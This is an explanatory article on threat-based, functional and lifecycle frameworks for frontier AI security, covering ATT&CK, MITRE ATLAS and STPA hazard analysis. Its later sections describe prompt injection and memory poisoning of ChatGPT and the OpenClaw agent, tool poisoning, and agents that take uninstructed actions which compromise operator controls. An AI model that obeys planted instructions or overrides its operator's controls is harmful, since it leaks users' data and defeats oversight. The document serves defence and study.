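# Threat-based frameworks for frontier AI safety and security

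## What a threat-based approach is

A threat-based approach to AI safety and security means planning defences by starting from an adversary, someone trying to harm an advanced AI system or use one to do harm. The method comes from computer security, where defenders built two of its best-known tools, the cyber kill chain and the ATT&CK catalogue, in the early 2010s. In 2023, researchers proposed adapting the method to the most capable AI models.

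An outsider might want to steal the weights of a company's newest language model. The weights are the billions of numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, beyond the reach of the developer's filters and monitoring. To plan for this, a security team has to work out who would try, what they would want the weights for, what steps they would take, and what would stop them at each step. The thief might be a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service, and might want to resell the weights, catch up with a competitor, or use the model in a way the developer blocks. They would have to find out which people and machines can reach the weights, obtain that access, move to the storage system, and copy out a very large file unnoticed. The company can give fewer people access, harden its logins, and cap the rate at which data leaves its network.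 The answers depend on one another, because a cap on outgoing data may stop a criminal in a hurry but do much less against an intelligence service that can copy slowly for months.

### Threats, vulnerabilities and risks

Frontier AI refers to the most capable AI models. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) uses a definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which describes frontier models as large-scale machine-learning models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Read strictly, this excludes every model already released, so it is more practical to use the term loosely for the best general-purpose models of the day. The models that qualify change as the technology advances, and a frontier model from October 2023 is now far behind the best.

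In everyday use, people often confuse "threat" with "vulnerability". TaoSecurity's 2006 blog post *Threat Term Used Properly in Government Report* defines a threat as "a party with the capabilities and intentions to exploit a vulnerability", and a vulnerability as a weakness in the thing under attack. For example, an intruder who exploits a hole in a web server's software is a threat, and the hole is a vulnerability.

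The US standards agency NIST uses "threat" far more broadly. Its glossary entry for *threat* covers any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation through an information system, including a burst pipe in the server room as well as a spy. The narrower meaning, which covers only parties with intentions, is more useful for a threat-based framework because only those parties change their behaviour in response to a defence. NIST's entry for *vulnerability* includes weaknesses in procedures and internal controls, such as an engineer's account that can still access the weight storage two years after the engineer changed teams.

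According to Rolling Thunder Security's summary, NIST's guide to risk assessment treats risk as a function of the threat source, the vulnerability, the likelihood that an attack occurs and succeeds, and the resulting impact. The forgotten account is one vulnerability, and a curious student and an intelligence service are two threats that might exploit it. The intelligence service poses a much greater risk because it is more likely to succeed and could do more with the model afterwards.

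A threat model sets out which adversaries might cause a harm, what they want, what they can do and the steps they would take. NIST's entry for *threat modeling* classes it as a form of risk assessment that models both attack and defence. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), AI companies and research institutions have widely turned to threat modeling, and the common threat models among major developers concern products that help build biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or automate AI research. The last of these has no obvious adversary, so "threat model" in AI can evidently mean any worked-out path to harm. The security sense, which is the one that matters here, requires an actor who chooses the steps.

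Defences come in layers because any one of them can fail. Engineers call this defence in depth, and Ee and colleagues take their statement of it from the US nuclear regulator, which advises against relying exclusively on any single layer, however robust. They illustrate it with an accident on 23 January 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. Of that bomb's four safety mechanisms, the fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft made two more ineffective, so only a low-voltage switch prevented the explosion. An intelligent adversary would deliberately try to defeat several layers together, so it is better to check the layers against a whole plan of attack than to count them. AI developers have at least adopted layered defences. The second key update of the *International AI Safety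 Report* (2025) describes them combining safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards.

### The cyber kill chain

The kill chain began as a military's description of its own attacks. US targeting doctrine divides an engagement into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), and the word "chain" reflects the fact that a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns*, turned the idea round. They worked at the defence company Lockheed Martin, where they faced well-resourced groups that ran intrusion campaigns for years and got past antivirus software and patching. What such a group has to do, they argued, falls into seven stages, in this order:

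1. Reconnaissance: the attackers research and select their targets.
2. Weaponisation: they package malicious code in something they can deliver, such as an ordinary-looking document.
3. Delivery: they get the package into the target's environment.
4. Exploitation: the code runs, by way of a software flaw or a deceived user.
5. Installation: the code establishes a lasting foothold.
6. Command and control: the foothold opens a channel through which the attackers can work inside the network by hand.
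7. Actions on objectives: they do what they came for, typically taking data out.

The thief reaches the model weights only at the seventh stage, so defenders have a chance to prevent the theft at each earlier stage. Hutchins and colleagues make the strong claim that "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary."

Weak defences at every stage can together stop most attempts, but a persistent attacker may still get through. Suppose the defences at each of the seven stages stop three in ten of the attempts that reach them, independently of one another. An attempt then gets through all seven stages with probability 0.7⁷, or about 8%. However, the groups that Hutchins and colleagues had in mind try repeatedly. If nothing changes between attempts, an attacker who tries twenty times has a probability of 1 − (1 − 0.7⁷)²⁰, or about 82%, of succeeding at least once.

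The method depends on defenders changing their defences between attempts. Hutchins and colleagues want analysts to reconstruct every stage of every intrusion, including the failed ones, and use what they learn to improve the defences. Attackers reuse tools and infrastructure because new ones cost money, and each reuse gives the defender something to recognise. Their example follows one campaign through three attempts in seven months. In December the defenders blocked the delivery, and when they studied the package they found an exploit that was new to them. In March the attackers used the same exploit but changed the packaging and the delivery. The defences at those two stages no longer worked, but at least one mitigation was in place at another stage. By June the defenders had detections and mitigations layered from weaponisation to command and control.

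Defenders can plan their responses with a table that lists the stages of an attack down the side and six possible actions across the top: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive, and destroy. At the exploitation stage, for instance, monitoring software on the machine can detect an exploit, a patch can deny it, and memory protection can disrupt it once it has started. Blank cells show where a defender might spend next.

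Hutchins and colleagues concluded that such attackers have no inherent advantage over defenders, which is probably too strong as a general claim. It fits an attacker who must pass through every stage in order and adapts more slowly than the defenders, but Ee and colleagues object that real attackers do not always follow that order.

### ATT&CK

ATT&CK (Adversarial Tactics, Techniques, and Common Knowledge) grew out of an experiment at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Since 2010 MITRE had run a "living lab" inside its own corporate network, where one team imitated known attackers and another tried to detect them. Both teams needed a common list of what attackers do. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum et al., 2018) dates the first version to September 2013 and the public release, with 96 techniques under nine tactics, to May 2015.

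The catalogue is a hierarchy of tactics, techniques and procedures, which security people shorten to TTPs. A tactic is an attacker's goal at one point in an operation. A technique is a general method of reaching that goal, and many techniques divide into more specific sub-techniques. A procedure is a particular way a real attacker carried out that method. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives an example in which the tactic is to obtain login credentials, the technique is to extract them from a computer's operating system, and the procedure is the exact combination of tool and target that an attacker used.

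The tactics have no set order, unlike the stages of the kill chain. Attackers' goals change during an operation, so an intrusion may skip some tactics and return to others. One technique can also serve several tactics.

Strom (2018) writes in *ATT&CK 101* that MITRE needed something other than the kill chain partly because kill chains were "too high-level to relate behaviors to defenses". For example, the kill chain's installation stage tells a defender that the attacker will try to set up a lasting foothold, but not which log to read or which setting to change. The nearest tactic in ATT&CK is persistence, under which MITRE lists separate techniques, such as abuse of the operating system's task scheduler. A defender can act on that by recording every new scheduled job and investigating the odd ones. Technique entries also list the data that would reveal the behaviour and the mitigations that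 could prevent it, where any exist.

A framework can also be too specific. Databases of individual software flaws are very concrete, but Strom and colleagues find them far removed from the circumstances in which an attacker would use a given flaw. They describe ATT&CK as a mid-level model, specific enough to connect with a defence and general enough to apply to many attackers. They add that a defence built around attackers' behaviour should last longer, because habits are harder to change than clues such as network addresses and file fingerprints, which attackers can change easily. This also applies to the kill chain as Hutchins and colleagues used it, since their analysts collected many such clues.

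MITRE takes most of its entries from publicly reported incidents and adds some from research into methods that attackers are likely to adopt. This keeps out far-fetched attacks, but Strom and colleagues admit that it also leaves a gap, because the vast majority of the incidents that defenders discover never become public.

Defenders took to it all the same. In a 2020 survey of 325 large and medium-sized enterprises in the UK, the US and Australia, which Ee and colleagues cite, 81% said they used ATT&CK. The catalogue has also grown a great deal since 2015. MITRE's *Updates* (October 2026) gives these figures for version 20, released on 13 October:

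| Domain | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Attacker groups | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise (company networks and cloud) | 15 | 227 | 479 | 178 | 44 |
| Mobile devices | 12 | 78 | 47 | 20 | 13 |
| Industrial control systems | 12 | 78 | 26 | 14 | 53 |

Goals change more slowly than methods. The list of enterprise tactics has grown only from nine to 15, while the number of techniques has more than doubled. MITRE added the latest tactic by splitting "defense evasion" into stealth and defence impairment (*Updates*, April 2026). The October release also includes new AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

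### From computer networks to frontier AI

Ee and colleagues wrote their report at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, in October 2023 and posted it on the preprint server arXiv in August 2024. They wanted to help developers and policymakers check whether layered defences left gaps, and they took three approaches from cybersecurity to do so. A functional approach sorts the activities an organisation must perform, and a lifecycle approach assigns activities to the phases of a model's development. A threat-based approach catalogues attackers' tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), drawing both on attacks that have happened and on those that research suggests are possible.

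They argued that a defence can look reasonable to the developer who built it and still fail against a skilled opponent who searches for its gaps and optimises against them. The opponents they had in mind were states, criminal groups and other non-state actors, and, more tentatively, sophisticated AI systems that pursue long-term goals with a high degree of autonomy. Including AI systems stretches the borrowed vocabulary a little, since whether they have intentions is open to dispute. The method can probably be applied without settling that question. It requires only that a system's behaviour be goal-directed enough to find a way round an obstacle, and a defender can plan for that behaviour whatever its cause.

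Ee and colleagues modeled their approach on ATT&CK rather than the kill chain, which they thought too simple for the variety of risks that frontier AI presents. They also noted that AI attacks could look very different from network intrusions. A spy may spend a long time deepening access to a network before acting, while someone who wants a chatbot to produce forbidden output can often just type into the public interface. They doubted that attacks would stay this simple, because attacks on frontier AI might become much more complex. Stealing a model's weights, however, can closely resemble a traditional network intrusion.

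The report's lasting contribution is to divide the subject into two categories. Ee and colleagues call the first "effect on model". It covers the TTPs people use to manipulate a model or draw unwanted behaviour from it, for example by getting past its guardrails. Theft and corruption of a model also belong in this category, and "attack on a model" is a plainer name for all of these. The second category, "effect on world", covers the TTPs people use to harm other people or systems with a model's help, or more plainly, attacks using a model. In 2023 MITRE's ATLAS, the companion to ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems, dealt mainly with attacks on models and had one broad technique for misuse.

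A single plot can involve both an attack on a model and an attack that uses it. For example, a person might bypass a model's guardrails and then use its answers to plan an intrusion at a power company. Ee and colleagues allow for this in their definition, under which harm to the world can follow from a successful attack on a model or from a model having too few safeguards. The distinction is still useful, mostly because different people are responsible for the defences. The developer can strengthen the guardrails, but the power company has to secure its own network. Ee and colleagues therefore thought that a catalogue of attacks using models might support defence in depth for society at large, while a catalogue of attacks on models mainly helps the organisations that build and run them.

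This version of the idea comes from their report, which no longer describes the current state of the field well. At the time, they found no comprehensive catalogue for either direction, and they offered their own lists of tactics only as illustrations. Threat modelling has since become standard advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), lists it as a risk management practice alongside capability evaluations and incident reporting.

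Analysts first list the attacks they have seen or have reason to expect. They then write scenarios of how a particular actor could cause a particular harm, and estimate which steps matter most. They match defences to those steps, test whether the defences hold, and update all of this work as attackers and models change.

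## When to use a threat-based, functional or lifecycle framework

This work on adversaries is useful only if someone is trying to cause the harm. Even then, a developer has to decide who is responsible for each defence and when in a project to build it. Functional frameworks help assign responsibility by listing the kinds of safety and security work an organisation has to do. Lifecycle frameworks help with timing by attaching that work to phases of development.

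### Functional frameworks

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) is the usual example of a functional framework. NIST wrote it for critical infrastructure, and organisations of all kinds now use it. Its top level is a short list of functions. Version 1.1, which was current when Ee and colleagues wrote, had five: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Version 2.0 added "govern", and *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST guide, puts governance at the centre of all risk management. Each function divides into categories and then subcategories, which describe outcomes the organisation should achieve.

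NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF), which the agency released in January 2023 and is now revising, has the same structure. Its functions are govern (build a culture of risk management), map (identify the context and its risks), measure (assess and track those risks) and manage (rank them and act on them). One subcategory, Govern 1.5, calls for an organisation to plan regular reviews of its risk management and decide who carries them out. It doesn't specify a method, so a ten-person start-up and a frontier developer can meet it in very different ways. Ee and colleagues hope that a focus on outcomes will help users avoid "checklist compliance", although a company can also treat outcomes as a checklist.

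Both frameworks are general, so particular industries write profiles that select the outcomes most important to them. The profile for election infrastructure links its priorities to tasks such as maintaining the voter roll. For frontier AI, Ee and colleagues relied on draft guidance from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at UC Berkeley. The guidance's high-priority activities include setting limits on acceptable risk and consulting the risk assessment before each decision to go ahead. Ee and colleagues propose that developers then take several independent measures for each priority. For example, several teams might separately identify possible misuses of a model, and someone else might look for flaws in their conclusions.

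Much of the work done under a functional framework helps against attacks that nobody has foreseen, because clear authority, tight access controls and good monitoring are useful whoever the intruder is. But a company may have something in place under every heading and still not know where to spend its next million dollars, or whether its defences would stop a given attack.

### Lifecycle frameworks

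The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) drew up a general lifecycle for AI systems, which NIST adopted in the introduction to the AI RMF. Its six phases are:

1. plan and design
2. collect and process data
3. build and use the model
4. verify and validate
5. deploy and use
6. operate and monitor

Ee and colleagues adapted these to frontier models. They widened the third phase to "train and align", because developers first train a model on a large amount of data and then train it further to remove harmful behaviour. They also replaced a single deployment with a staged one that starts with trusted users.

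Diagrams of software development usually run from left to right, so engineers call doing safety work earlier "shifting left". One reason to do it is that late fixes cost more. Ee and colleagues compare them to finding out, after a skyscraper is built, that some of the steel in its concrete is defective. Another reason is that some attacks happen early, such as tampering with training data. A third reason, specific to AI, is that developers have great difficulty removing knowledge from a model once it has learned it, and later safeguards mostly try to keep that knowledge out of the model's outputs. A developer worried about biological weapons might therefore remove research on enhancing pathogens from the training data, although the model may still infer some of it from the remaining data.

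A lifecycle framework also draws attention to decisions that are hard to reverse, such as whether to release a model or publish its weights, and to the need for monitoring afterwards. Work that continues through every phase, such as security against insiders, fits less well. The phases describe only what the developer does. After OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, outside programmers soon built autonomous agents on top of it, and a developer that looked only at its own activities could easily have overlooked them.

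### One risk in all three frameworks

Theft of model weights shows the differences. Ee and colleagues found no place for it in the AI RMF and thought the CSF fit better. A security chief using CSF 2.0 would make one executive responsible for the weights, list every copy and every account that can reach it, restrict access, monitor for unusual transfers, and decide in advance who may disconnect the cluster. This is a good way to find duties nobody has taken on.

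A functional framework is a poor way to find out whether the defences fit the attack. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, NIST's draft profile of the CSF for AI includes keeping protected and regularly tested backups of critical AI assets. Backups are a sensible precaution against an attacker who destroys the weights, but each one is another copy to guard against theft, and no recovery plan can undo a theft. The security chief will notice this conflict only if they consider theft specifically.

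A lifecycle framework makes the timing of security work clearer. Intermediate versions of the weights exist during training, often long before release, so a team that plans its security around release leaves the training cluster exposed. Testing may then bring in outside evaluators, and deployment usually puts copies on more machines. If the company decides to publish the weights, theft no longer matters. However, Ee and colleagues could not assign weight security to any one phase. If a different team runs each phase, closing old accounts may not be assigned to any of them.

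A threat-based analyst would ask which adversary wants the weights and how they could get them. Ee and colleagues point out that ordinary data-loss software cannot stop some methods of stealing or replicating a model. A company might meet every CSF outcome on data protection and still be vulnerable to these methods. If an engineer copies the weights to a public folder by mistake, the damage may be just as bad, but no attack scenario includes the mistake because nobody planned it. The CSF inventory of copies, or a check before each release, is more likely to catch it.

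The table below adapts the comparison by Ee and colleagues, with the maturity of each approach brought up to date where there is news.

| | Functional | Lifecycle | Threat-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Organise risk work and divide up money and responsibility | Put safety work in the right phase | Prepare for particular adversaries |
| User | All levels, from board to engineer | Development and operations teams | Security specialists; executives need a digest |
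| Strength | Protection that carries over to unknown risks | Early fixes, and monitoring after release | A check on whether defences would stop a determined opponent |
| Blind spot | Priorities, and coverage of any given attack | Work that spans phases, and what outsiders do | Harm without an adversary |
| Maturity | CSF 2.0 complete; AI RMF under revision | Several general models; no agreed frontier version in 2023 | Strong for computer networks; still growing for AI |

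### The 2023 gap analysis

Ee and colleagues tried out the functional and lifecycle frameworks on the voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI that the White House announced in July 2023. The companies promised to test their systems before release, share safety information, protect model weights, let outsiders report vulnerabilities, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publish key facts about their models and research risks to society. Ee and colleagues left out an eighth commitment, to use AI on society's great challenges, because they considered it too general.

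They first matched each commitment to subcategories of the AI RMF. Nearly every category under the map and measure functions had a matching commitment. The manage function had almost none, and under govern they found little about risk culture, staff training or the accountability of leaders. The companies had promised to test their models but not to delay a release if the results were bad.

The commitments clustered towards the end of development when sorted by phase. Two of the seven belonged to evaluation, and none specifically to data collection or training. Ee and colleagues concluded that more could be done early on, such as curating training data, and after release, where they wanted standards for monitoring and incident response.

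Ee and colleagues left out the threat-based approach because, without a comprehensive catalogue of attacks, they had too little to compare the companies' commitments with. Their exercise could therefore establish that all seven companies had promised to protect their model weights, but not whether the safeguards would keep out a criminal group, let alone an intelligence service. They also deliberately set a low standard, because the commitments were brief and not meant to be complete. They checked whether each kind of defence was present, without requiring several independent layers of it.

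### Harms without an adversary

A threat model requires somebody who chooses the steps, and much of the harm from AI has no such person behind it. Ee and colleagues give mass unemployment as an example. If it happens, it will probably be because thousands of employers each decided, lawfully and for ordinary reasons, to use AI instead of staff. A defender has no intruder to detect or step to block, and the remedies lie in tax, training and labour law.

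Brittle systems are less clear-cut. Suppose a hospital's scan-reading model starts to make mistakes when the hospital buys a new scanner. A threat analyst might find this weakness, since an attacker could exploit it, but only if someone had a reason to attack that hospital. Ee and colleagues also class the spread of misinformation as a structural harm. That is true of a false rumour that people pass on in good faith, but a government's disinformation campaign has an actor with a plan, so threat modelling suits it well.

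AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, have made accidents a more pressing concern. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to act, so the definition excludes incidents in which an outsider hijacks an agent.

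The agencies recommend ten voluntary practices, from preparing technical controls to informing the government and the public, and refer to the CSF throughout. Monitoring an agent and being able to shut it down are useful whatever made it misbehave, so a functional framework works well here. An analyst can also build a threat model that treats the agent itself as the adversary. Doing both is probably worthwhile, because an agent that works around obstacles needs stronger controls than one that only makes mistakes.

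### Hazard analysis

Many older safety engineering methods, such as fault tree analysis, trace a bad outcome back to the part that failed. These methods can miss dangers that arise when parts interact, even if none of them fails. Engineers in aviation, rail and the car industry use systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for such interactions. STPA treats safety as a matter of control: who gives commands, what they know at the time, and when a command would do harm.

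Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

1. The analysts list the losses they want to avoid and the hazards, meaning states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions.
2. They draw the control structure, with every person, team or program that gives commands, what each one controls, and what feedback comes back.
3. They take each command in turn and work out how it could be unsafe.
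4. They write loss scenarios that explain how the unsafe command could come about.

In the third stage, analysts consider four possibilities: the command is never given, it is given when it does harm, it is given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts for the wrong length of time. Suppose a manager can give a coding agent permission to change a company's live systems. Even without an attacker, the manager could cause harm by withholding permission the agent needs to repair a worsening fault, or by granting it when the agent would break something the manager did not know was connected. The manager might also grant permission before the tests have finished, or forget to withdraw it when the job is done.

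*STPA* analysts can find losses that occur even when every component in a control loop operates properly, a possibility that *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes. In the example, the manager might rely on an accurate test report about last week's model while the agent runs on this week's.

The method takes time, though perhaps less than one would expect. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. According to Google, doing the same analysis at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot concerned ordinary service reliability, so it shows that the method can be used with modest staff time but provides little evidence of how well it works on frontier AI. Mylius found that, as of 2025, AI developers' safety frameworks mentioned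 workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for identifying hazards.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a generic frontier AI company, which they modelled from public documents. They assumed that the company already had sensible safeguards, including limits on outgoing data, monitoring, human review of code and restricted environments for at least some agents, and looked for the risk that remained. They defined loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

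The STPA part lists six losses and focuses on two, the loss of intellectual property and the loss of human control over the company's own code and infrastructure. It identifies eight hazards. One is that the safeguards do not match the capabilities or autonomy of the model in use, which a routine upgrade could cause overnight. Reversing this hazard gives the requirement that safeguards must match or exceed the model's capabilities and autonomy at all times. The analysis then adds "if-then" rules for what the company should do if it finds that it has breached this requirement.

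Timing was one of the main problems they found. A correct command to stop an agent can still come too late, and the public material they used described a monitoring delay of 30 minutes, in which a fast agent can do a great deal. They used one of the related methods to check whether companies' published safety frameworks and the relevant laws added up to a complete system of control. They found a named controller with authority to expand a deployment but none with authority to cut it back. The other method, which deals with everyday variation in how people work, suggested that routine practice can slowly make safeguards less independent.

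These results are leads that a company's own staff would have to follow up. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a control missing from the public record may well exist in private, and that other analysts would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards. Threat scenarios also depend on who writes them.

Carlucci and colleagues also explain why they did not break loss of control into steps and assign a probability to each. Analysts can do that for cyberattacks because ATT&CK supplies standard steps and many real attacks have been recorded over the years. Loss of control has no agreed list of steps, and no catastrophic case has happened. STPA can be used without an agreed list or past cases. It also combines well with threat modelling because, as Mylius points out, a threat model can supply some of the hazards that the analysis starts from.

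### Whether to begin with the functional framework

Ee and colleagues advised developers and policymakers to adopt the functional approach first because it had the most material ready to use and people at every level of seniority could work with it. Three years later, the CSF supports this advice better than NIST's work on AI does. CSF 2.0 is complete and in use, while the AI RMF is still in its first version. NIST's additions to the AI RMF, such as a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for operators of critical infrastructure in April 2026, have been for broad audiences.

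NIST tries to join the two subjects in IR 8596, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). The profile goes through the six CSF functions and sets out considerations for securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. The first and last of these correspond roughly to attacks on models and attacks using models, so the profile is a functional framework with some threat-based elements. It is for any organisation that uses AI or faces attackers who do, which makes it rather general for a company that trains frontier models. Because it is a cybersecurity document, it also leaves most harms that don't involve an adversary to other frameworks.

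The profile is not finished either. NIST released the preliminary draft on 16 December 2025, took comments until 30 January 2026, and held three working sessions in April and May. In mid-November 2026 the project page, now titled NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and listed no later draft.

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA comes closer to a functional framework for frontier developers, but it covers only incidents in which agents act without instruction. NIST may also develop resources to help model developers prepare for incidents, including attacks, misuse and malfunctions, according to its bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

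NIST itself is making more use of the threat-based approach. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and ways to mitigate them, with a focus on agents. It classifies attacks by the stage of the lifecycle at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December.

The advice of Ee and colleagues is therefore still sound for a company that has yet to decide who is responsible for what, and CSF 2.0 is the natural place to start. The advice is a weaker reason to delay threat modelling. The mature part of the functional approach is general cybersecurity, and a company that follows it closely will still not know how strong its defences have to be. A developer whose weights an intelligence service might want to steal should start modelling that threat at once, and should do a hazard analysis before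 it lets an agent change its own systems.

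## Cataloguing attacks on AI models

A developer modelling threats needs a list of known attacks to start from, since no security team will think of them all. The fullest public list of attacks on AI models is probably ATLAS, which MITRE built with Microsoft and other contributors and patterned on ATT&CK. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* dates the first version of ATLAS to 2020. Many of the early entries concern models that sort things into categories, such as malware detectors. An attacker can alter a file so that the detector misjudges it (evasion), corrupt the data the detector learns from (poisoning), or query it until they can build a working copy (extraction). Language models brought prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in an attacker's text as though they came from its user.

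### The structure of ATLAS

The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics. Fourteen come from ATT&CK and keep a cross-reference to it, so a security team can use one notation to follow an intruder from a stolen password to the model itself. The other two exist only in ATLAS. "AI model access" covers every way of accessing a model, from typing questions into a public chatbot to full knowledge of its internals. "AI attack staging" covers preparation, such as training a stand-in model to practise on. Attackers can do some of this preparation on their own machines, where the target's defenders are unlikely to notice.

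ATLAS also holds case studies, which break an attack into steps and link each step to a technique. One describes two people in China who defrauded a local government's tax system from 2018 and collected $77 million. Only two of its eight steps involve the AI model, a facial recognition service that accepted a fake video. The rest are mostly purchases and paperwork, such as buying strangers' identity data and sending false invoices. A defender who looked only at the model would have missed most of the chances to stop the fraud.

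### An entry for context poisoning

An agent's context is everything its language model reads before deciding what to do, including the user's request, earlier messages, saved memories and results from other software. The table combines MITRE's entry for poisoning that context with notes from MITRE (2026), an investigation of attacks on OpenClaw, a popular agent.

| Field | Context poisoning |
|---|---|
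| Goal | Persistence: keeping influence over the agent after the first contact |
| Technique | Getting instructions or false information into material the agent will read again |
| Sub-techniques | Poisoning its saved memory; poisoning a continuing conversation thread |
| Evidence | Demonstrations by security researchers |
| Affected component | The memory store or message history of an agent or chatbot |
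| Known defences | Filters on what the model reads and does, logging, memory controls, barriers between components, narrower permissions |

An analyst fills in an entry like this by working back from a report of an attack. In one of MITRE's case studies, researchers at the security company Radware sent an email with hidden instructions to an inbox connected to ChatGPT. When the user later asked for help with the inbox, ChatGPT read the email and followed the instructions. The researchers also got ChatGPT to save instructions in its memory. An analyst would list the saved memory under context poisoning, because it affects later conversations, and the email, which was the entry point, under a different technique.

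The remedy depends on which component is affected. Starting a new conversation removes instructions in a thread, but not those in memory. Threads can also be shared, so if an agent works in an office channel, one person's message can change how it behaves towards everybody else.

MITRE found that OpenClaw's agent stored web pages, its user's commands and the output of add-ons in the same way, with no expiry date and no record of how far to trust each. MITRE addresses this with a defence it calls memory hardening, which includes recording where each memory came from, restricting who can change it, and keeping earlier versions to restore. An entry like this gives a defender somewhere to start, but it doesn't show how well any of the defences work.

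It can be hard to tell one technique from another. Suppose an intruder corrupts a record in a company database and an agent then looks it up. MITRE calls this tool data poisoning, because the lookup tool itself worked properly. If the tool is malicious, MITRE calls it tool poisoning. The agent may read the same false text in both cases, but the company has to clean and protect the database in the first case and stop using the tool in the second.

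### Maturity grades

MITRE has graded each technique by the strength of the evidence for it since version 5.0.0 of ATLAS, released in September 2025:

- **Feasible:** researchers have shown that it works in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise (a simulated attack by testers) or a demonstration on a realistic system.
- **Realised:** a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

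Tool poisoning has examples of all three grades. An attacker might make a tool return misleading results (feasible), hide instructions in the description that an agent reads before using the tool (demonstrated), or put harmful code in the tool itself (realised). In the realised case, somebody published a package that let agents send email through the Postmark service. The package was harmless until it had passed 1,000 downloads a week, when an update began sending the publisher a copy of every email.

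In its OpenClaw report, MITRE treats maturity as a proxy for how likely an attack is in the real world. That's a sensible way to choose what to fix first, but a technique's grade depends on what victims notice and disclose, so criminals may already be using a "demonstrated" technique undetected.

MITRE's incidents also include attacks that failed. In July 2025, someone slipped code into an extension for Amazon's coding assistant. The code was meant to launch an agent and have it delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon distributed it in an official release, and only a syntax error kept it from running. Including such a case is reasonable in a record of what attackers try, but a company that wants to know how much damage to expect will need other evidence.

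### Growth since September 2025

Version 5.0.0 had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. The July 2026 release, ten months later, has 16 tactics, 37 mitigations and 68 case studies. CyberDefenders counted about 101 techniques in the May release, or about 170 with sub-techniques, so the number of techniques had grown by about half in eight months.

Agents account for much of this growth. MITRE developed the first group of agent techniques with Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. The July data file contains 35 top-level techniques that date from version 5.0.0 or later, and MITRE marks 22 of them as applying to agents. Most of the other 13 are ordinary intrusion methods, such as stealing the cookie that keeps a user logged in.

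The agent techniques exploit an agent's ability to act. An attacker can plant instructions in web pages or documents that the agent is likely to read, then use its tools to send out private data or delete files. Attackers can also steal an agent's settings, which often contain passwords for other services, or change them so that the agent acts without asking for the user's approval. They can also launch their own agent inside a victim's network, although MITRE points out that they then give up some control over what happens.

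Zenity also contributed a case study of SesameOp, a backdoor whose operators sent commands to infected machines through an OpenAI service. The traffic looked like ordinary AI use. MITRE grades this technique as realised.

MITRE now publishes ATLAS monthly. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) describe this change, a filter that sorts techniques by maturity, a faster process for investigating major incidents, and early work on emulating attacks. They thank 16 organisations for their contributions. Most are banks, security companies and other large businesses, and Microsoft is the only major AI developer among them. This may explain why far more of the new entries concern companies that use AI than companies that train frontier models.

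Security researchers also strongly influence what gets into the catalogue. MITRE labels each case study as an incident or an exercise, though CyberDefenders describes the case studies as real attacks on real systems. Ten of the 11 that MITRE added in June and July 2026 are exercises, meaning researchers carried them out. The other is about Storm-2139, a group that used stolen customer credentials to get into Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and sold ways around its safeguards.

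### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw, first called ClawdBot, is an AI assistant that people run on their own devices and talk to through ordinary chat apps. It can take actions without continuous supervision. Within ten days in early 2026, security researchers showed four ways to attack it:

- **Exposed control panels (25 January).** A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels on the public internet. Through them he could read credentials for connected services and tell the agent to run commands.
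- **A poisoned add-on (26 January).** The same researcher published an add-on with hidden instructions in OpenClaw's public registry. It made the agent run a command that contacted his server.
- **A malicious link (1 February).** One click was enough to change the agent's settings and run commands on the user's computer.
- **A malicious web page (3 February).** Hidden instructions on the page made the agent run a script. The script planted further instructions in the agent's future system prompts (the standing instructions it receives at the start of a task), and an attacker could then send it new commands.

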